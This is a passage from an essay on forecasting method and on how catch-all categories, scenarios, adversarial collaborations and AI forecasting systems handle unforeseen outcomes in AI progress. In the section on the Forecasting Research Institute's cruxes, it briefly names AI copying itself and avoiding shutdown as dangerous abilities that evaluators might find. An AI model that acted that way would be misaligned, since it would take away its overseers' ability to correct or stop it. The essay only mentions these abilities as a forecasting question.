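| Causes | Full list | Short list, if students had fully adjusted | Short list, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 53.2% | 53.2% | About 86% |
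| Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 39.0% | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 46.8% | About 14% |

Removing the three missing causes and rescaling the rest to 100% would give "all other problems" 7.8 / 61.0, or 12.8%. The students' answer was very close to that, so they almost completely ignored the missing causes, including ignition problems. In a second study, people who saw a short diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

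Slovic and colleagues reported that professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The results mainly supported the first explanation, and confusion about categories added to the problem.

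The 46.8% figure comes from other students' estimates, since nobody counted real breakdowns. The experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list they are given, but it doesn't show which answers were more accurate.

### What this means for "something else"

A forecaster who names three routes to general-purpose AI and gives 10% to "something else" probably chose that figure with those three routes in mind. In the car experiment, people's catch-all estimate would have had to be more than three times as high to be consistent with the answers given for the full list. That ratio depends on how much of the list the experimenters removed, so it doesn't justify tripling every catch-all estimate. But AI forecasters have a harder task than the students, who only had to recall things they already knew about cars.

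The second study is relevant to errors of form. People may think an event is less likely if a list leaves out some of the ways it could happen, as in the example of the forecaster who considered only olympiad proofs in Lean.

A survey organizer could run the same test on AI researchers by removing an important outcome from half the questionnaires. If the probability given to "something else" is barely higher on those copies, it is a poor measure of what the respondents expect. The evidence from cars suggests that adding a catch-all does not make people think of more outcomes, and that they usually give it too low a probability.

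### Longer lists and imagined outcomes

A longer list leaves out fewer outcomes, but it can give the listed ones too much weight. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more total weight when the diagram split it into two branches.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking political experts to work through branching scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. The added detail made many different futures seem more likely, and some experts gave probabilities that summed to more than one, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and were usually the better forecasters.

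At least the total is easy to correct. Suppose an expert gives 60% to A, 40% to B and 30% to C, and exactly one of them must happen. Subtracting ten percentage points from each brings the total from 130% to 100%. The table adds up the squared gaps for all three outcomes.

| What happens | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| C | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The correction helps whatever happens, and it requires no knowledge of the subject. But it can't undo the effect of vividness. If the expert gave C 30% only because they had just written a gripping story about it, C's probability will still be too high compared with those of A and B.

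Another method is to treat an event as if it had already happened. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested this in *Back to the Future* (1989). People explaining an event that had definitely happened gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, than people explaining why it might happen. Certainty seemed to matter more than whether the event was in the past or the future. The psychologist Gary Klein later recommended a similar exercise, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and writes down why.

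The additional reasons weren't necessarily better, and the experiment did not test whether they came true. The exercise also needs an event to start from, so it is better suited to finding new routes to a known outcome than to finding new outcomes. For example, if a panel in 2021 had imagined that an AI had won an olympiad and asked how, it might well have thought of proofs in ordinary prose. Writing a story can also raise a new question, as Kokotajlo's did about chatbots' feelings. Both exercises can add to the list of possibilities, but Tetlock's results suggest that they may make forecasters' probabilities less accurate.

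### Questions written by people who disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to use a debate to produce better questions. It brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

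Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most had to have an answer by 2030. The Institute gives an example of what a fairly informative crux looks like for someone who puts the risk at 25%. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, in which case their estimate would fall to 6.2%. If the answer is no, it would rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the starting point, as they should:

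0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Experts spent weeks looking for this question, but learning its answer would lower this person's expected Brier score on the catastrophe question only slightly, from 0.188 to 0.179, or by about 5%.

The best question that both groups found useful was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, again about 5%. Ten unrelated questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would leave about 60% of the original gap (0.95¹⁰). The actual questions overlap, because an AI that can copy itself is more likely to have other dangerous abilities, so ten of them would probably close less of the gap.

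The probabilities hardly converged during the project. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited a change outside the project, which was that politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The exercise did better at finding questions. Popular topics, including AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes. The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. Worried participants asked about progress in making AI safe, while sceptics asked about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An organizer from either group would probably have left out much of what the other group considered important.

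One very informative question was whether the participants' colleagues would change their minds by 2030. It could catch events that no question named, because if many sceptics become worried, something important has probably happened. However, a forecaster who gets this question right still won't know what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks new information is the more likely reason for such a change of mind, but people may also just follow their friends.

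### Questions that leave the form open

Organizers can also ask questions broad enough to cover developments they haven't imagined. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of portable music players, which changed how people listen to music without automating concert halls. A question about the share of a concert hall's work done by machines would have missed this change. Similarly, a company may design a new menu that machines can cook instead of automating an existing restaurant.

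Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, faced a related problem with the phrase "leading lab". A list of today's leading labs would leave out any newcomer, so the group counted any lab that, within the past two years, had trained a model using at least a hundredth as much computing power as the largest training run up to that time. A company founded next year can qualify even if nobody foresaw it. The rule would still miss an important lab that found a way to train models with much less computing power. Applying it also requires data on training runs, which companies may stop publishing.

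For vaguer ideas, Sempere discusses a proposal by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to combine several overlapping questions into an index. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. If AI meets three of the five, a simple index is at 60%, while any single question would show complete success or complete failure. An index can therefore register an ability that arrives in a partly unexpected form. But it takes more resources, forecasters find near-identical questions dull, and five definitions written in the same year may all share the same mistaken assumption.

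These methods let a question cover more outcomes without anyone having to name them. It is unclear whether they make the probabilities more accurate, but they make it easier to grade a forecast fairly, because an unexpected new product or company counts towards the result.

Sempere suspects that the right hypothesis about AI is often missing from forecasters' lists, and cites the widespread failure to foresee language models. He still prefers probability forecasts to scenario planning, because a scenario may assume even more strongly that the writer knows what form events will take, and may offer no way of noticing that all the hypotheses are poor. A forecaster who gets a surprising score on a question can at least see that something is wrong.

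### AI forecasters

Language models now make forecasts, usually inside a program that guides their research. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

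This agreement would be stronger evidence if the three were likely to make different mistakes. FutureSearch's system considered vaccines, nasal sprays and cleaner air, and concluded that the target would be extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". Its explanation gave no probability for such acceleration, the development most likely to make its forecast wrong.

AI forecasters have caught up quickly on ordinary questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reports that by July the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish the best AI forecasters from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test. On 20 August, AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, which has an interest in such results, but he warns that the Cup is more like an exhibition than a strict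 test, and luck plays a large part in it. Preseen's system came third in the spring but had dropped to 40th by July, early in the summer round. In September, Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, still put Metaculus' professional forecasters slightly ahead. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

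These systems are good at thorough research. To forecast an Ethiopian election question, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic, and for a question about the Pope's travels it followed Vatican newsletters. De Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour, which lets it base almost every step on how often similar things have happened before, but an outcome of a completely new kind has no such history. De Neufville also says the systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. That would be a serious weakness in looking for unlisted outcomes.

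AI could explore combinations of events that people would never have time for. Ten yes-or-no factors can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and Alexander points out that a model could easily make a forecast for each one. It would need to be good at conditional questions, which are about how likely one thing is if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, models did much worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Even a perfect model would only combine the ten factors it was given, so it would miss any important factor that nobody had listed.

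The Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study how well models predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like to measure how often each outcome occurs, which is impossible with history. However, a game's rules limit what can happen in it, so accurate predictions in Freeciv won't show how well a model predicts events outside the rules.

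Being right about the questions on a list also doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the subject. Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, says this can be shown mathematically and discusses defensive forecasting, a technique that sets each new probability to cancel out the errors in earlier ones. Its forecasts can match long-run frequencies without any theory of why things happen, but it wouldn't help a forecaster decide which question to ask next.

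So far, AI can estimate probabilities roughly as accurately as the best human forecasters, and much more cheaply. None of these results shows that it expands the list of outcomes being considered.

### Whether AI is a special case

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and AI solved one in September. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.95², or 0.90. One such miss proves little, since one in twenty of the events that a good forecaster rates at 5% should happen. But forecasters have underestimated AI year after year, which is more worrying.

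General forecasting skill may even be a disadvantage here. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The leaders have an interest in making bold predictions, but they also see new models before anyone else.

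Sempere had suggested a reason for this in 2023. People who practise on short-term questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, and that habit may mislead them over longer periods. Scoring also rewards the habit. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of 20 years without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. When that happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a perfect record and will beat one who correctly says 2%. A tournament that selects the people with the best records may therefore select people who underestimate the chance of surprises.

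Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. One argument for their view is that questions about AI are closely related. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a sudden speed-up, and 20 questions all depend on it, then one year in ten all 20 forecasts will be too low, which should count as one error. This could explain a single bad year, but it is less convincing for misses that run from the 2021 benchmark contest to 2026, unless one long speed-up caused them all. Some forecasts, such as the AI Digest group's for FrontierMath, also weren't too low.

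Whoever is right, a larger catch-all category would have made no difference to the Millennium forecast, because the event was already on the list and the forecast was wrong about how soon it would happen.

Unusual political events are a harder test. Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, decided that these systems weren't suited to the question, and admitted that this looked bad because he wants others to trust the systems. He may be right, but nobody has a record of forecasts on events this unusual, so nobody can tell when rejecting a system's forecast is justified.

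That gap will matter more if Nardo is right that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI goes. AI forecasters do well on elections and other ordinary political questions, so they could help with routine questions about AI, such as whether an AI law will pass a vote, but they have not yet shown that they can predict a new kind of law.

### Answers in the forecaster's own words

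A forecaster who writes an answer instead of choosing from a list can name something the organizer never thought of. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model to forecast this way. They generated thousands of questions from news reports, and the model gave a short answer to each, such as a name, and a probability. On events from May to August 2025, it performed about as well as much larger commercial models. Training improved the accuracy of both its answers and its probabilities.

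Scoring this kind of forecast takes a slightly different rule. If a forecaster gives an answer with probability *q*, one suitable rule awards 1 − (1 − *q*)² points when the answer is right and takes away *q*² when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average score is:

*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*²

The average score is highest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, which scores *p*² on average. An answer with a 40% chance of being right therefore scores 0.16 on average, while one with a 5% chance scores 0.0025. A forecaster who may give only one answer will always choose the most likely and leave out the strange possibility at 5%. Allowing several answers would help, but the strange one would still add very little to the score, so few people would spend much time looking for it.

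Open answers widen the list of outcomes within a question, and in this experiment the probabilities also improved. But Chandak and colleagues wrote their questions from reports of what had already happened, so they knew which subjects had become newsworthy. A forecaster in 2021 could have answered "a chatbot" to a question about the most popular new software of 2022, but only if someone had thought to ask about software and about that year.
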